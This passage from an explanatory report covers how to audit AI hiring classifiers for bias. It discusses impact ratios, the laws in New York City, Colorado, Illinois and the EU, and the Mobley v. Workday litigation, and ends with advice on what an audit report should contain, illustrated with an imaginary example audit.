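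The repair also produced many more rejections, which the ratios don't show. On Adult, the reset changed 8.0% of decisions. Only 0.90% of all decisions went from rejection to acceptance, and the rest of the changes were from acceptance to rejection. Applying all these changes would reject more than half of the people the classifier had accepted and cut the acceptance rate from 12.8% to about 6.6%. Part of the improvement in the ratio comes from accepting fewer people in the favoured groups.

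### What the law requires in late 2026

The most specific rule is New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city department that enforces the law, the auditor must calculate impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to act on a bad result, but other discrimination laws still apply.

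Evidence from matched pairs or ablations can't replace these calculations. The auditor has to use records of real applicants, unless there are too few for a statistically significant result, and may not guess anyone's race or sex from other data. These requirements are a minimum, so the auditor may also explain what caused a low ratio.

The required figures can miss a penalty. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so an employer who interviews only the top 5% could shortlist very few women even when the audit finds near parity. The required categories also leave out age, religion and disability. DCWP published a public comment on the draft rule with the opposite objection, that a difference in scores is not necessarily bias and an audit should also consider whether the scores are valid.

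Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, and the state's auditors found at least 17.

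Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law drops the annual impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* says the law focuses on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. Providing evidence about internal features would therefore be voluntary, though it could help the person who reviews a rejection.

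Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice of its use, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires transparency and human oversight. When the Act was adopted in 2024, these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, so employers should check which date applies. The Act sets no threshold for impact ratios. Ablation results could support a developer's account of a system's risks, but they would not fulfil the Act's duties on their own.

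US federal agencies have moved away from cases based on disparate impact, or harm to a group from a practice that looks neutral, whether or not anyone intended it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in April 2025 to stop using the theory in enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still use it. The law firm Fisher Phillips expects fewer federal cases but more from state agencies and private plaintiffs.

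### Mobley v. Workday

The leading private case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in California federal court. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that Workday's hiring software discriminated against them by race, age and disability. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim together. She said the critical issue was whether the system has a disparate impact on that group. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

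In one claim, the plaintiffs allege that hiring algorithms can pick up proxies for illness, such as medical leave or a pattern of treatment and recovery, and screen applicants out because of them. The judge let these allegations go forward in June 2026, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The judge has not decided whether they are true.

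An auditor with access to the model could help settle the question by adding a medical leave to otherwise identical applications, measuring the change in score, and ablating the features responsible. The same approach could help with age. In filings of November 2026, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday points out that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and had no data on applicants' ages. Comparing matched applications with different graduation years would not require those data.

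Such a test can show what a model does to an application, but the plaintiffs' case also needs evidence that the model scored the applicant and that the score affected the result. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the case. It says that 112 of the employers involved had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same outcomes from both. The judge will hear both sides in March 2027 on whether the applicants can sue as a group.

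### What access each method needs

Anyone who can submit applications and see the scores can run matched pairs. Ablation requires much more.

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs, occlusion, resetting an input | Scores or decisions for inputs of the auditor's choice |
| Comparing reliance with the evidence | The same, plus reliable outcome records |
| Impact ratio | Real decisions and each applicant's group |
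| Gradients and integrated gradients | Gradients of the score |
| SAE features, ablation, moving a direction | Activations and the ability to change them, which usually means the weights |
| Averaging attributions over retrained models | Training data and code |

For a commercial system, the vendor usually has the model's weights, its customers have the applicants' records and the final decisions, and an applicant may learn only that they were rejected. Workday says that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. An auditor might therefore need cooperation from several companies to reproduce one score.

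A lawsuit does not guarantee access to a company's bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a May 2026 order that let Workday withhold such data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. The court also found that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data, because it didn't control that data. Workday did have to disclose documents on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools. According to PYMNTS, it also had to produce the historical data behind its bias audits.

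The order gives companies a reason to keep their tests private. Maatman and colleagues advise them to have lawyers direct bias testing to preserve privilege. A company that follows this advice may learn a lot about its classifier's penalties without any outsider being able to check the results.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only query a model will miss problems that they could find with access to its weights, activations and gradients. It also argues that auditors should see documentation, training data and the results of internal tests. Vendors worry about trade secrets and stolen weights, so the paper suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards. For example, auditors could run ablations on the vendor's computers without being able to copy the model.

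In a hiring audit, the case for access to the model's weights is strongest after a matched-pair test has found a gap that nobody can explain. If the auditor only wants to know whether medical leave lowers a score, unlimited queries may be enough. Running the internal tests on a similar open model is a poor substitute, because the results may not hold for the model being audited.

### What to put in the report

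A report should identify the exact version of the classifier, the prompt and the cut-off, so that another auditor can repeat the work and dispute its findings. Wu and Xiao found that even field names affect the result. In one set of tests on Sonnet, leaving out all the proxies understated the effect by about 14 points, and using different field names did so by about 8.

The entries below come from an imaginary audit of a hiring classifier that penalises women's clubs. Scores are logits, and ranges are 95% intervals.

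| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Test inputs | 600 pairs of English-language résumés for office jobs, identical except for a women's or a mixed club |
| Score gap | −0.42 (−0.49 to −0.35) |
| Changed decisions | 27 applicants lost an interview and 3 gained one |
| Features tested | Four SAE features for women's organisations, chosen on other résumés |
| Effect of joint ablation | Closes 0.31 of the gap (0.25 to 0.37); 0.11 unexplained |
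| Controls | 100 sets of four random features, equally active; largest effect 0.05 |
| Evidence for relevance | Club type did not predict results on a skills test marked without names |
| Failed searches | No feature found for disability groups, despite a gap of −0.12 in matched pairs |
| Blind spots | Age and religion not tested; no résumés in other languages; no access to recruiters' final decisions |

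The auditor should report a failed search as carefully as a successful one. If the report lists no feature for disability and doesn't mention the failed search for one, a reader might assume that the classifier treats disability fairly. The auditor should also say how many features, layers and groups the search covered.

"No effect found" means little unless the report also gives the smallest effect that the test could reliably detect. For matched pairs, this is about

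$$\delta_{\min} \approx \frac{2.8\, s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. A test would detect a true gap of this size about 80% of the time. With the 600 pairs in the example and a standard deviation of 0.875, the smallest detectable gap is 0.10. With 40 pairs it would be 0.39, so a test that small could easily miss a penalty almost as large as the one for women's clubs.

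If the classifier's answers vary from run to run, the auditor should repeat the measurement and report the variation. Wu and Xiao had to combine two runs of GPT-5.6 Terra to estimate the effect of the labels because single runs differed so much. The report should also state the size of the penalty separately from the judgement that it is unjustified, and name the evidence or rule behind that judgement. An employer who disagrees about the relevance of a career break can then dispute the judgement without disputing the measurement.
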